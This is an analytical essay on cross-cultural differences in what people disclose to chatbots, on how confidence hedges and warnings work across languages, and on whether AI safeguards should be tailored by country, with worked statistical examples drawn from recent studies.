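In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) come closest to comparing real disclosures across countries. They paid 1,252 people on a crowdwork site to donate their complete ChatGPT histories, a total of 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. An AI model sorted the conversations by whether the user was mainly asking for information, requesting a task or "expressing", meaning sharing emotions, statements or reflections.

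Expressive conversations grew from a few percent of the total to roughly a fifth or more in every country. New kinds of users don't fully explain this growth, because the expressive share also rose among 449 people with long histories, by an average of 13.7 percentage points between their first three active months and their last three. The rise was 16.2 points in Brazil, 15.7 in India, 10.5 in Nigeria and 9.6 in Pakistan. The researchers suggest that people may have learned that giving context gets better answers, or that newer models may lead people to share more.

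A fifth is not a disclosure rate, however. When one of the researchers checked a sample by hand, only 35 percent of the conversations that the model had labeled expressive really were, by the study's definition. The model had also found only 78 percent of the truly expressive ones. If those rates hold generally, the true share is about:

$$0.20 \times \frac{0.35}{0.78} \approx 0.09$$

But even 9 percent could underestimate disclosure. In many of the apparent errors, the user revealed something personal while asking for something, such as by listing symptoms before asking about a medicine. The label also depends on the majority of a user's messages, so someone who mentions an HIV diagnosis once in a long conversation about insurance would count as asking for information.

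Conversation topics differed more clearly between countries. Health made up 17.3 percent of Brazilian conversations and 10.1 percent of Indian ones. Self-reflection and emotional conversations were among the five largest topics in Brazil but not among the top 15 anywhere else. These differences may have little to do with nationality. The Brazilian participants were 55 percent women with a median age of 32, while the Indian participants were 23 percent women with a median age of 25. People with the most to hide may also have refused to donate their chat histories, possibly more often in some countries than in others.

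A similar study limited to English would miss some of the most personal material. Indian participants held 89 percent of their task conversations in English but only 69 percent of their expressive ones. Most of this gap arises because people discuss different subjects in different languages. But even among conversations about emotional struggles and self-worth, 71 percent of the expressive ones were in English, compared with 81 percent of the others.

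### Emotional support in seven Western countries

*From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan et al., 2026) surveyed 4,641 people in the United States and six Western European countries in November 2025. The share who had used a chatbot for emotional support ranged from 20 percent in France to 59 percent in the United Kingdom. These figures are less reliable than the sample size suggests. Each country's sample includes 184 to 200 users but 128 to 750 non-users, so the researchers seem to have kept recruiting until they had enough users. The percentages therefore depend heavily on whom the survey company invited. The British and American participants were also younger and better educated than the others.

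British and American users viewed chatbots' trustworthiness and privacy most favorably, and Dutch users least favorably. Country accounted for about 6 percent of the variation that remained after adjusting for characteristics such as age, religion and social status. This is close to the 7 percent in the 35-country survey of willingness to let AI take on roles.

The survey also included a small test of behavior, inviting users to paste in the last message they had sent a chatbot for emotional support, without identifying details. Overall, 54 percent entered something, with a high of 67 percent in the UK and 39 percent in Germany. Although the Dutch were the most skeptical about trust and privacy, 51 percent of them responded, more than in Spain or Germany. But users were sharing these messages with researchers, not a chatbot, and 213 of the 731 responses were filler text, refusals or similar.

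### Relational mobility

Psychologists have a well-tested explanation for why people in some countries tell their friends more. It is based on relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. Telling friends a secret shows commitment, which helps keep them when they could easily leave. In societies where friendships are more fixed, sharing a secret does less to strengthen them, and a secret that damages your reputation can leave you isolated for a long time.

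In *Relational Mobility Explains Between- and Within-Culture Differences in Self-Disclosure to Close Friends* (2010), Schug, Yuki and Maddux asked 74 Japanese and 93 American students how likely they would be to tell their closest friend things such as their biggest secret and greatest failure. The Japanese students averaged 3.46 on a five-point scale and the Americans 4.15. The difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers accounted for how easily students thought people around them could form new relationships and leave old ones.

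The theory doesn't explain the whole gap between the countries. The American students were also 0.81 points more willing to confide in a family member, a slightly larger gap than for friends. Relational mobility didn't reliably predict disclosure to family in either country, which is to be expected if people can't easily replace their relatives. Something else must make American students more open with their families, and it might make them more open with friends too.

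The pattern for friends and partners extends well beyond these two countries. Thomson, Yuki and colleagues (2018), in *Relational mobility predicts social behaviors in 39 countries*, surveyed 16,939 people and found that relational mobility explained up to 54 percent of the variation between societies in disclosure and intimacy. Much of Latin America scored high on relational mobility, although researchers usually describe the region as collectivist. *Does relational mobility vary across national regions?* found a similar link within Brazil, where people in states with higher relational mobility disclosed more to close friends. It is less certain what the scale measures, because in one of two studies in *Friendships are more group‐oriented in the United Kingdom than in Japan*, the gap in relational mobility between the two countries disappeared after adjustment for friendship style and social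 status.

All this research is about disclosure to people. A chatbot won't leave if its user doesn't confide in it, so the main reason to confide in a friend doesn't apply. Relational mobility would predict more disclosure to chatbots only if people brought their habits from friendships to chatbots.

Six of the seven countries in the emotional support survey also have a relational mobility score, which allows a rough check. Japan scores −0.41 and Mexico 0.36.

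| Country | Relational mobility | Used a chatbot for emotional support | Users who entered a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.21 | 20% | 59% |
| Netherlands | 0.20 | 21% | 51% |
| United States | 0.18 | 31% | 58% |
| Spain | 0.13 | 49% | 47% |
| United Kingdom | 0.04 | 59% | 67% |
| Germany | −0.01 | 25% | 39% |

Of the six countries, France and the Netherlands have the highest relational mobility but the lowest use of chatbots for emotional support. Across all six, relational mobility has a correlation of about −0.4 with this use and 0.3 with entering a message. Both correlations could easily be due to chance with so few countries, and the six cover less than a third of the range in relational mobility between Japan and Mexico. A survey in Japan and Mexico would be a much better test.

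### Saving face with a machine

Fear of embarrassment leads to the opposite prediction. If people in Japan tell their friends less because they could lose their place in a group over a damaging secret, they have more to gain from confiding in something outside the group, such as a chatbot. The same goes for anyone who would lose face by admitting to depression or debt. Americans should confide in chatbots more than Japanese people do if habits carry over from friends to machines, but the gap should shrink or even reverse if chatbots remove the fear of judgment.

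Americans could disclose more to chatbots than Japanese people do, even if only the Japanese prefer telling a chatbot to telling a friend. Suppose that, on the scale Schug and colleagues used, Japanese students scored 3.80 for telling a chatbot their secrets and American students scored 3.90. The Japanese students would still prefer the chatbot to a friend by 0.34 points, while the Americans would prefer the friend by 0.25. Researchers therefore need to ask about both a chatbot and a person in each country, because asking only about chatbots would miss the effect of face.

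There is reasonable evidence that people value a listener who doesn't judge. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of companion apps such as Replika. One found it easier to confide in a companion because "she's just a bot, so she's not going to judge you". In the emotional support survey, users rated freedom from judgment 4.10 out of 5 as a benefit, just behind round-the-clock availability and low cost.

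Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) compared two chatbots with participants in the United States in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*. One chatbot introduced itself as a companion that would remember the conversation, and the other as a stranger that would forget it. When the first conversation was about loneliness, people felt more comfortable confiding in the stranger. When it was about hobbies, comfort didn't differ reliably, and people enjoyed talking to the companion more. The researchers didn't read the conversations, so the experiment shows how people felt rather than what they revealed. Running it in Japan as well would show whether a forgetful chatbot has more appeal where losing face matters more.

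Concern about security, as well as face, might lead people to confide in machines. *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (2024) describes research in which people were more willing to disclose to a chatbot than to a human because they believed a machine handles information more securely. An experiment could separate the two explanations by telling half the participants that a company employee in another country might read their messages. People who care mainly about security should then disclose less, while people who fear losing face with their friends and neighbors have less reason to change.

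Amat-Lefort and colleagues use stigma to explain why Britons turn to chatbots more than Americans do, citing studies from 1974 and 2013 that suggest mental health care is more stigmatized in Britain. Chatbot use is also high in Spain, where stigma has fallen, so there they point to poor access to care instead. The survey measured neither stigma nor access, and one or the other could be used to explain high use in almost any country.

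### Access to care, the law and the company behind the chatbot

Access to care could strongly affect what people tell chatbots. A person who has waited six months for a therapist may tell a chatbot things that someone with an appointment tomorrow would save for the therapist. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that India and Brazil, where health is a leading topic, have far fewer doctors per person than most rich countries. But in the emotional support survey, users reported higher social status than non-users, which doesn't fit this explanation well, since wealthier people can usually get care more easily. Higher-status people may be more used to chatbots. Researchers would learn more by asking each participant how long they would wait for an appointment than by comparing national health systems.

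Data-protection law could lead people to confide more because they feel protected, or less because consent notices and news about fines remind them of the risk. But it can't explain the largest differences in Europe. France and Spain are both under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, yet use of chatbots for emotional support was 20 percent in one and 49 percent in the other.

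Distrust of companies may change what people disclose more than how much. Chiu and Foote distinguish privacy towards the chatbot from privacy towards the company that runs it. The people they interviewed told companion chatbots intimate things but also took steps to protect personal information from the company. A user might describe a failing marriage in detail without giving a real name. A study would record a lot of disclosure from this user if it counted sensitive topics, but none if it counted names and addresses.

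It is also unclear how much people care which organization or country receives their data. Tran and colleagues showed their American participants scenarios in which ChatGPT passed their conversations to someone else. People objected less if they had given consent or if the data were anonymous. Neither the type of recipient (a hospital, a technology company or a government agency) nor its location (the United States, the European Union or China) made a detectable difference. People who have reason to fear their own government might well answer differently.

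### The same disclosure under two laws

People in two places who disclose the same things might not run the same risk. Two American women might each tell a chatbot, "I've been depressed since I ended my pregnancy last month," one in a state where abortion is legal and the other in a state that bans it. A study of disclosure would give them the same score because each has revealed a mental health problem and an abortion.

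The risk each woman takes depends on how likely it is that someone obtains the message and on what happens then:

$$\text{expected harm} = P(\text{someone obtains the message}) \times \text{harm if they do}$$

Suppose that in the first state there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone obtains the message, and that the embarrassment counts as 10 units of harm. The expected harm is 0.001 units. In the second state, investigators have a reason to look for such messages, so suppose the chance is 1 in 1,000. If a criminal case against her or someone who helped her counts as 100 units, the expected harm is 0.1 units, a hundred times as high. The numbers are invented, but the chance that someone obtains the message and the harm that results plausibly rise together. The same would be true for someone who tells a chatbot about a suicide attempt in a country where attempting suicide is a crime.

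Some users seem to take such risks into account. Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, interviewed 18 people who had asked chatbots about sexual or reproductive health, some from states that ban abortion and some from states that allow it. Most accepted the privacy risks because the answers were useful, but they worried more about asking questions on abortion. Few did anything to protect themselves beyond saying less or deleting data.

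Other users may not know how little legal protection their conversations have. Kaleva and colleagues describe an earlier study of 21 people who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support. Participants often assumed that American health privacy law covered these conversations, and many considered what they said about their mental health less sensitive than financial data. Amat-Lefort and colleagues note that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has acknowledged that conversations with a chatbot lack the legal confidentiality of conversations with a doctor.

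Unequal risk also makes low disclosure hard to interpret. If women in states with abortion bans tell chatbots less about their pregnancies than women elsewhere do, it may be because disclosure is riskier for them, not because they value privacy more. A researcher comparing two countries with different laws could easily mistake that caution for a cultural difference.

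## Adapting confidence cues and warnings

Developers control what an assistant tells users about its own reliability, though they can't change abortion law or shorten the wait for a therapist. They could translate one set of hedges into every language, choose hedges separately for each language, show confidence as a number, link to sources, or ask users for their own answer first. These are all calibration cues, which should help people judge when to rely on the assistant.

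### What a better cue would have to do in Japanese

Rathi and colleagues put the overreliance risk of GPT-4o's confident answers at 11.72 percent in Japanese and 7.47 percent in English. A developer could match the English figure by lowering either the error rate of those answers or readers' reliance on them:

$$\text{error rate needed} = \frac{7.47\%}{78.91\%} \approx 9.5\%, \qquad \text{reliance needed} = \frac{7.47\%}{14.85\%} \approx 50\%$$

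To match the English figure, which is only a convenient target, the error rate of confident answers would have to fall from 14.85 to about 9.5 percent, or reliance on them from 78.91 to about 50 percent. Cutting each by a fifth would also be enough. But better wording can't make up for a model that is usually wrong. The smaller Llama model's confident Japanese answers were wrong 70 percent of the time, so reliance on them would have to fall to 11 percent.

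Lowering reliance also leads readers to reject correct answers, and about 85 of every 100 confident Japanese answers from GPT-4o are right. If a general warning cut reliance to 50 percent for both right and wrong answers, readers would accept about four fewer wrong answers and 24 fewer right ones out of every 100 confident answers. That could be worthwhile when a mistake is dangerous and checking is quick, as when a reader can check a medicine dose against the leaflet, but it is not worthwhile for most trivia.

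To lower the error rate without improving its knowledge, the model has to hedge the answers it is most likely to get wrong. Suppose it hedges 26 of those 100 answers, and 30 percent of the 26 are wrong, twice the usual rate. The error rate among the remaining confident answers falls to about 9.5 percent, so the Japanese risk appears to match the English one. But about eight of the hedged answers are wrong. If readers still rely on 40 percent of hedged answers, they accept three of those eight, plus five or six wrong answers that still sound confident. In total, they accept about nine wrong answers instead of about 12, but they also accept seven fewer right ones. The overreliance measure leaves out hedged answers, so it overstates the improvement.

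Hedging at random would be worse, since the error rate of confident answers would stay at 14.85 percent. Readers might also learn that hedges mean nothing, and Japanese speakers already relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English, so adding hedges might not reduce reliance either.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) shows how important it is to hedge the answers that are wrong. In its puzzle task, a person describes a piece and an AI picks it from 24 similar ones. The researchers showed 210 people recordings of these exchanges and asked how they would respond. People who saw only the AI's usual message accepted 78 percent of its wrong choices and couldn't distinguish them from right ones. For another group, the researchers added a precise description of the chosen piece, plus a hedge whenever they knew the choice was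 wrong. This group accepted only 36 percent of wrong choices and still accepted 74 percent of right ones.

A real assistant can't reliably identify its own wrong answers. When Poelitz and colleagues placed hedges according to the model's own uncertainty instead, people followed the hedges but didn't make better decisions. The model had been more uncertain about the wrong choice than the right one only about 55 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. The experiment didn't compare cultures, but it suggests that developers should check whether hedges appear on the answers most likely to be wrong before they adjust the wording for each language.

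### Translating hedges or tuning them

Translating a standard list is the cheapest option, but phrases that look equivalent can convey different degrees of doubt. The raters in Rathi and colleagues' study classed "It is likely X" and the French "C'est probablement X" as moderate, but "Es ist wahrscheinlich X" as weak. A competent translator might use all three for the same level of confidence. With only three raters per language, some of this difference may come from the raters. Still, the climate report's Chinese edition shows that even an official translation can turn "unlikely" into "impossible".

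To tune hedges for one language, a developer would collect the phrases the model uses in it, then measure how often speakers rely on an answer with each phrase and how often those answers are right. The developer would then train the model to use the phrases people rely on most for the answers most likely to be right. This takes a lot of data. In the bilingual experiment, 45 people saw each Japanese phrase, which gives a margin of error of about 12 percentage points for a typical strengthener. Narrowing it to five points would take about 250 people per phrase. The developer might have to repeat the work for every new model, and perhaps for every subject in which the model uses a phrase differently.

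Terranova and colleagues built a tool that could reduce this work. It stores phrases that native speakers have rated, finds the ones closest to a new phrase, and uses their ratings to predict how confident the new phrase will sound. On average, its predictions missed the raters' mean by about 7.5 percentage points. It also predicts how widely people's readings will vary. A developer could use it in reverse to find a phrase that conveys the model's actual confidence.

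However, adjusting how confident a phrase sounds and adjusting how much people rely on it could call for opposite changes in Japanese. High-certainty phrases sounded milder to the Japanese raters, so matching perceived confidence would mean using stronger phrases. But Japanese speakers already relied on strengtheners the most, which is a reason to use milder ones. Since the aim is to prevent people from acting on wrong answers, it is better to measure reliance, even though doing so is more expensive.

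### Numbers, sources and answering first

A number such as "70 percent" needs no translation, but it is only useful if it is accurate. Terranova and colleagues compared several ways of getting confidence from small and medium-sized open models on multiple-choice questions. The percentages that models stated were the worst calibrated, even worse than verbal hedges. Models favored multiples of five and sometimes stated less than 25 percent confidence in the answer they had picked from four options, although a random guess would be right 25 percent of the time. The best source was the probability the model internally assigned to each option. When models answered without being given options, the probabilities of the words they wrote were slightly worse calibrated than hedges.

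The best method also depends on the task. In the puzzle task, the model's internal probabilities were far too high, averaging 97 percent when 53 percent of its choices were right. Poelitz and colleagues got much better estimates by separately asking the model how likely each piece was. Developers would have to run this kind of test in every language, since in Grimbly's study of African languages, stated percentages hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Even an accurate percentage might not have the same effect everywhere, because people may take different risks at the same odds.

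Source links let users check an answer instead of relying on the model's stated confidence. They help only people who open them, and many participants in the chatbot experiment by Yazan and colleagues never opened a web page. A link to an English page is also of little use to someone who reads only Japanese. It would be fairer to link to sources in a language the user can read, where good ones exist.

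An explanation can be harder to check than a source. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that a readable, persuasive explanation can misrepresent how the model reached its answer, which may give users unjustified confidence. In the drone-control experiment, showing students the reason for a detour raised acceptance in all three countries, but the detours always worked, so the result doesn't show whether explanations help people reject bad advice.

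Asking users to answer first gives them something to compare with the assistant's answer. If the woman with the fever has written down 400 mg, she is more likely to notice that the assistant's 600 mg is different and look for the leaflet. If she has no idea of the dose, the question only makes her guess.

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested a different cue, an AI that sometimes withholds advice. The 455 participants each made eight financial decisions. The researchers told one group that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to be useful, and it gave no advice on two randomly chosen decisions. The other group got advice every time. All participants gave their own answer first, so the experiment can't show whether answering first helps.

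In the last two decisions, when everyone got advice, selective advising raised acceptance from 38.2 to 53.3 percent among the 115 people who rated their financial skills highest. Among the others, acceptance fell from 73.4 to 68.1 percent, though this could be due to chance. The advice was always sound, so any fall in acceptance means more underreliance, but rejecting it was sometimes harmless because each decision had two equally good options. The effect of selective advising clearly depended on how people rated their own expertise. Two people who speak the same language may therefore need different cues, which tuning by language alone would miss.

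### Western drift in writing and advice

A hedge warns people that an answer may be false. It does little to warn them that the assistant may favor one culture's values or style, which is the concern when someone asks whether to accept an arranged marriage or lets an assistant finish a sentence about a festival.

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short essays in English. About half wrote with GPT-4o suggesting the next few words. Its most common suggestions included pizza and sushi for a favorite food and Christmas for a favorite festival. The AI supplied 53 percent of the text in the Indians' essays and 42 percent in the Americans'. With the suggestions, the average similarity between Indians' and Americans' essays rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale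 where 1 means the same.

The AI moved Indian essays towards unassisted American ones by 0.22 standard deviations, and American essays towards unassisted Indian ones by 0.12. Both shifts are small, but the AI changed style as well as subject matter. When participants wrote to a boss to ask for leave, a task that doesn't involve food or festivals, a classifier correctly labeled them as Indian or American 83 percent of the time if they wrote without AI and 60 percent if they wrote with it.

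AI drafts can shift people's writing away from Western styles as well as towards them. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, studied 86 Japanese and 89 American employees writing to a supervisor in their own languages. Each wrote one email alone, one from a direct AI draft, and one from an indirect draft full of apologies and polite requests. Compared with writing alone, Japanese participants used 3.7 fewer markers of indirectness per 100 words with the direct draft, and Americans used 4.9 more with the indirect draft. Drafts closer to each group's usual style changed their writing very little.

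This is largely what one would expect if people barely edit. On average, more than 85 percent of the words in the final emails came from the draft, so a draft unlike a person's own writing was bound to change that person's writing more. The researchers also chose the drafts to differ sharply. Still, the experiment shows that people will send a boss an email in an unfamiliar style, and a better draft may do more to prevent this than a warning. The models already adapt to some extent, since they wrote more indirectly when prompted in Japanese.

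AI advice may also differ from local values. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports a test of three models on ten personal dilemmas, framed for users in ten countries. Other AI models scored the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), and Jeripity Venkata compared it with answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about family, religion and authority. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local values. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India, but for Japan the advice was 0.43 points more collectivist. On one dilemma, whether to challenge a manager, the advice was more deferential than local values in general.

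An individualist lean is plausible, but the size of these gaps for particular countries is doubtful. The reference scores give Japan exactly 5.00 on divorce and Nigeria exactly 1.00. If those were averages on the survey's own scale, every respondent in each country must have given the most extreme answer. The scores seem to rank countries against one another, which would exaggerate the gaps for countries at either end. Even the "collectivist" advice for Japan scored about 3.7, on the individualist side of the midpoint. The study also relies on machine translation and on AI judges whose scores agreed only moderately.

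The study also suggests that a warning about a model's values would be hard to standardize. When the prompt named the user's country, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice slightly more collectivist and Gemini's slightly more individualist, while GPT-5.4's didn't reliably change. A warning that is accurate for a model in English might therefore be wrong for it in Hindi.

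### Showing people an AI's values

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) tested such a warning on 73 Indians and 76 Americans. Participants wrote two short texts in English on subjects like those in the earlier study by Agarwal and colleagues, with suggestions from GPT-4o. Before writing, some saw a bar chart of the AI's "values", based on GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from the World Values Survey, such as how important family and religion are. The researchers mainly measured what share of the final text came from the AI.

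| What participants did before writing | AI-written share, India | AI-written share, US |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the values questions themselves | 51% | 22% |
| Saw the AI's values | 36% | 11% |
| Answered the questions, then saw the AI's values | 41% | 20% |
| Answered the questions, then saw both sets of values compared | 38% or 48% | 18% |

The chart cut the AI-written share by an average of 20 percent, in relative terms, across the three groups that saw it. Only the group that saw the chart without first answering the questions differed significantly from the group with no chart. Its AI-written share was 23.8 percent, compared with 36.4 percent in the group with no chart, a relative fall of 34.6 percent. Its essays were also less alike than those written without the chart, while essays in the other two groups were more alike.

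Even the significant result is hard to attribute to the chart. Unlike the group with the large fall, the group with no chart had answered 15 questions about their own values before writing. It is fairer to compare the no-chart group with people who answered the questions and then saw the chart, and that difference wasn't significant. The test also appears to treat each person's two essays as independent. If a person's two essays tended to have very similar AI-written shares, the significant result would no longer meet the researchers' own threshold.

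The country results don't show that either Indians or Americans responded more strongly. In the group that saw only the chart, the AI-written share fell by more percentage points in India (15 versus 11) but by a larger proportion in the United States (48 percent versus 30 percent). Each figure comes from only about 20 people. The table gives two values for one Indian group because the paper reports an average of 38 percent but a relative fall of 5.6 percent, which implies an average of 48 percent. The higher value is probably right because it fits the average the paper gives for all Indian participants.

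The experiment measured reliance rather than overreliance, since a suggestion about someone's favorite food is rarely wrong in the way a suggested dose can be. Most suggestions were neutral towards the values in the chart, so participants may have taken the chart as a general reminder to write for themselves. Showing another group an unrelated chart would help test this. If any reminder works, developers wouldn't need to measure a model's values in every language, which would help because those values seem to be unstable.

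### One cue or many?

There is a good case for giving everyone the same cue. Auditors can test it once and compare how people respond to it in different countries. Separate wording for seven languages and four levels of confidence would require at least 28 phrases, each with its own evidence. A standard cue also treats people consistently. If an assistant hedged more strongly in Japanese to offset readers' habits, a bilingual user who asked the same question in both languages might think it was less sure of its Japanese answer. A developer who uses one cue also doesn't have to guess anything about the user.

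The same wording can mean different things to different users, so a translated hedge can satisfy an auditor who checks the words while leaving Japanese speakers less protected than English speakers. Adapting to language also takes less guesswork than adapting to nationality, because the assistant can identify the language a user is writing in, though not how well the user knows it. Even within one language, readings may differ, and an Indian writing in English may not read a hedge as an American would.

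*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how models should express doubt, argues that a model should use similar expressions for similarly likely events but adapt them to the user's prior knowledge and past actions. Developers could do something similar across languages by standardizing a cue's intended effect and letting its wording vary. For instance, they might choose phrases in each language that lead users to check most answers that have a 30 percent chance of being wrong.

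An auditor could still compare languages by counting how many right and wrong answers people accept. To test whether tuning is worthwhile, researchers could randomly give speakers of each language either the translated cue or the tuned one, with the same mix of right and wrong answers. The tuned cue would have to reduce acceptance of wrong answers more than right ones, because an equal drop in both would mean it had only made people more suspicious.

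## Adapting protections to a user's country or inferred culture

An assistant only needs to know that a user is writing in Japanese to choose a hedge that suits Japanese readers. Some researchers want developers and regulators to also consider the user's country or culture. An assistant might then show more warnings in Turkey than in the United States, or use a less humanlike style in Brazil than in Japan.

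The argument for doing this needs five claims to be true:

1. People in some countries or cultures are more vulnerable to harm from AI assistants, for example because they overrely on them more.
2. Researchers can measure these differences, and the differences last long enough to design for.
3. An assistant can tell which group a user belongs to.
4. A safeguard tailored to a group protects its members better than a common safeguard would.
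5. The benefits of tailoring outweigh the harms.

### The case for culturally adaptive rules

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues base their case on their chatbot experiments. In the six-country experiment, humanlike features did not raise trust on average, contrary to what critics who treat humanlike AI as risky everywhere expect. In the ten-country study, 76.2 percent of participants wanted a chatbot more humanlike than the one they had just used. People can want things that are bad for them, but a worldwide ban on humanlike features would take away something popular without preventing any harm that these experiments detected.

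Humanlike design can have an average effect near zero across countries and still cause harm in one of them. Suppose it raises trust by 0.3 standard deviations in one country, lowers it by 0.3 in another and changes nothing in four more. The average across six equal samples is zero, and a regulator who looked only at that average would miss the increase in the first country. The researchers therefore recommend rules that depend on what people use a chatbot for, what it can do and who uses it.

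This is a sensible principle, and it doesn't require a separate rule for each nationality. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues write that they present the country results to show how much effects vary, "not to draw definitive country-level conclusions", so a regulator couldn't use those results to justify different rules for Brazil and Japan.

### Are some countries more vulnerable?

The evidence that people in different countries answer questionnaires differently is stronger than the evidence that people in some countries are more vulnerable. In the drone-control experiment, the Turkish students relied too much on one aid and too little on the other, so extra warnings on both might have improved their use of the first but worsened their use of the second. The persuasion experiments found different outcomes in India but did not show that the AI had more influence there.

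It is also unclear how long any difference lasts. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues collected their ten-country ratings between August and October 2024. In the two years since, people have become more used to chatbots, and chatbots have changed a great deal. A developer who set protections by country would have to keep repeating the measurements.

### Sorting users by country

Even a real and lasting difference between countries can be a poor guide to individuals. For example, the gap between the two clusters of countries in humanlikeness ratings was fairly large, with averages of 3.98 and 3.29, but it was smaller than the standard deviation within either cluster (1.19 and 1.25).

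Suppose a developer takes one person at random from each cluster and assumes that the person from the higher cluster found the chatbot more human. If ratings follow a bell curve, the developer will be right with this probability:

$$\Phi\left(\frac{3.98 - 3.29}{\sqrt{1.19^2 + 1.25^2}}\right) = \Phi\left(\frac{0.69}{1.73}\right) = \Phi(0.40) \approx 0.66$$

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The developer puts about a third of the pairs in the wrong order, compared with half for a coin toss. The calculation is approximate because people gave whole-number ratings from 1 to 5, so many real pairs would be tied.

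These humanlikeness ratings don't measure overreliance. Someone who finds a chatbot very human may still check everything it says, and a user's country could predict overreliance better or worse than it predicts the ratings.

An assistant would also have to decide which country to adapt to. Suppose the woman with the fever grew up in Ankara, lives in Berlin and writes to the assistant in English. Her birthplace, location and language point to different groups. The assistant could ask where she is from, but she might well not see how that is relevant to the tablets.

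Guessing a user's culture from their writing is less accurate than it sounds. In the study of AI writing suggestions, a classifier correctly labeled 83 percent of emails written without AI as Indian or American. Suppose an American service used this classifier, 5 percent of its users were Indian, and the classifier was equally accurate for both groups. Out of 1,000 users, it would label about 42 of the 50 Indians and 162 of the 950 Americans as Indian, so about four in five of the people it labeled Indian would be American. The classifier did worse on emails written with AI suggestions, so such guesses may become less accurate as more people write with AI.

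### Would a tailored safeguard work better?

Users in two countries can differ in vulnerability and still be best protected by the same safeguard. Suppose 40 percent of users in one country accept a wrong dose, compared with 20 percent in another. A link to the official leaflet halves both rates, while asking users for their own answer first cuts both by a quarter. The leaflet is the better safeguard in both countries. Tailoring makes sense if different safeguards work best in the two countries, or if a safeguard is so annoying that it is worth having only where the risk is high.

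None of the cross-country experiments on drones, humanlike chatbots and persuasion compared a safeguard designed for one country with a common one, so they can't show whether tailoring works. The drone experiment gives some support for starting with common features, since showing everyone the reason for a detour largely closed the gap between countries. But that feature reduced underreliance, and one that reduces overreliance might work differently.

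Adapting to a user's country is much easier to defend when it concerns facts a developer can look up. The woman with the fever needs the local emergency number and the name under which local pharmacies sell her painkiller. Someone who asks about abortion may need to know whether investigators in her state could obtain the conversation. An assistant can give this information without assuming anything about what Turks or Germans are like.

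### Harms from treating users differently

An assistant that adds warnings for Turkish users stereotypes them, treating each one as careless because of how other Turkish people behaved on average. Neutral safeguards, such as a link to a leaflet in Turkish, could avoid the insult, but a Turkish pharmacist who checks everything would still get extra prompts that an equally careful American would not.

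**Unequal protection.** Suppose two countries have 1,000 users each, and 300 in the first and 200 in the second never check an answer. If only the first country gets an extra prompt to check, the prompt misses 200 people who need it and reaches 700 who don't. Supporters of tailoring can fairly reply that a common safeguard also protects people unequally, as the Japanese hedges did. Tailoring could also add protection in some countries without removing any elsewhere. The drawbacks would then be some annoyance and perhaps some underreliance.

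**Paternalism.** Outsiders may be wrong about which users defer too much. The researchers who ran the drone experiment interpreted the Taiwanese students' acceptance of unexplained detours as automation bias, although accepting them was a good strategy. OpenAI warns of a related danger in the current rules for its models: a model that privately decides what someone really wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*).

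A defender of tailoring could answer that people can't choose freely if they don't know how often an assistant is wrong. That is a good reason to give people information and prompts they can dismiss, but it does little to justify denying adults in Brazil a friendly chatbot that adults in Japan can use.

An assistant that adapts protections to a user's country or inferred culture would most often be wrong about migrants, minorities and others who differ from their country's average or belong to more than one group. It might give a woman in Berlin protections designed for Germans, or switch to Turkish because of her name even though she chose English. Letting users correct the assistant's guess would help only if they know it has made one.

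**Profiling.** To infer a user's culture accurately, a company needs personal details such as their birthplace, religion or ethnic background. Relying on a phone's language setting is less intrusive but also less accurate. The company could reduce the privacy risk by making the guess on the user's phone and storing nothing. But even a temporary label could endanger a member of a persecuted minority if someone else obtained it.

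**Using the same knowledge to increase engagement.** If a company learned that giving its chatbot a human name made Brazilians more attached to it, the company could remove the name to protect them or keep it to hold their attention. How much the company would gain from tailoring is uncertain. Akbulut and colleagues describe one study in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, and another in which personalization had only small effects. Companies can test what increases engagement whether or not safety researchers study it, so avoiding the research wouldn't protect anyone. Publishing the results would at least give regulators the same information and let them restrict how companies use it.

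### The risk of keeping one default

A default that looks neutral may mainly suit the people researchers tested it on. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues point out that research on humanlike AI overwhelmingly concerns Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. Akbulut and colleagues make a similar point about earlier research on AI persuasion, which focused mainly on policy questions and on samples from the United States and the United Kingdom.

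Suppose a developer tests a warning on Americans, finds that it cuts acceptance of wrong doses from 30 to 15 percent, and translates it into 40 languages without testing it again. If the Hindi version sounds like a routine legal notice, acceptance among Hindi speakers might fall only to 28 percent. This possibility is a strong reason to test the warning in Hindi. Such a result would justify a better Hindi warning, but not a different policy for everyone the developer believes to be Indian.

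### What OpenAI changes between countries

OpenAI lets ChatGPT's language and tone vary between countries, but its *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) promises that localization "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". At the time, the company was testing a version for students in Estonia that incorporates local curricula and teaching methods.

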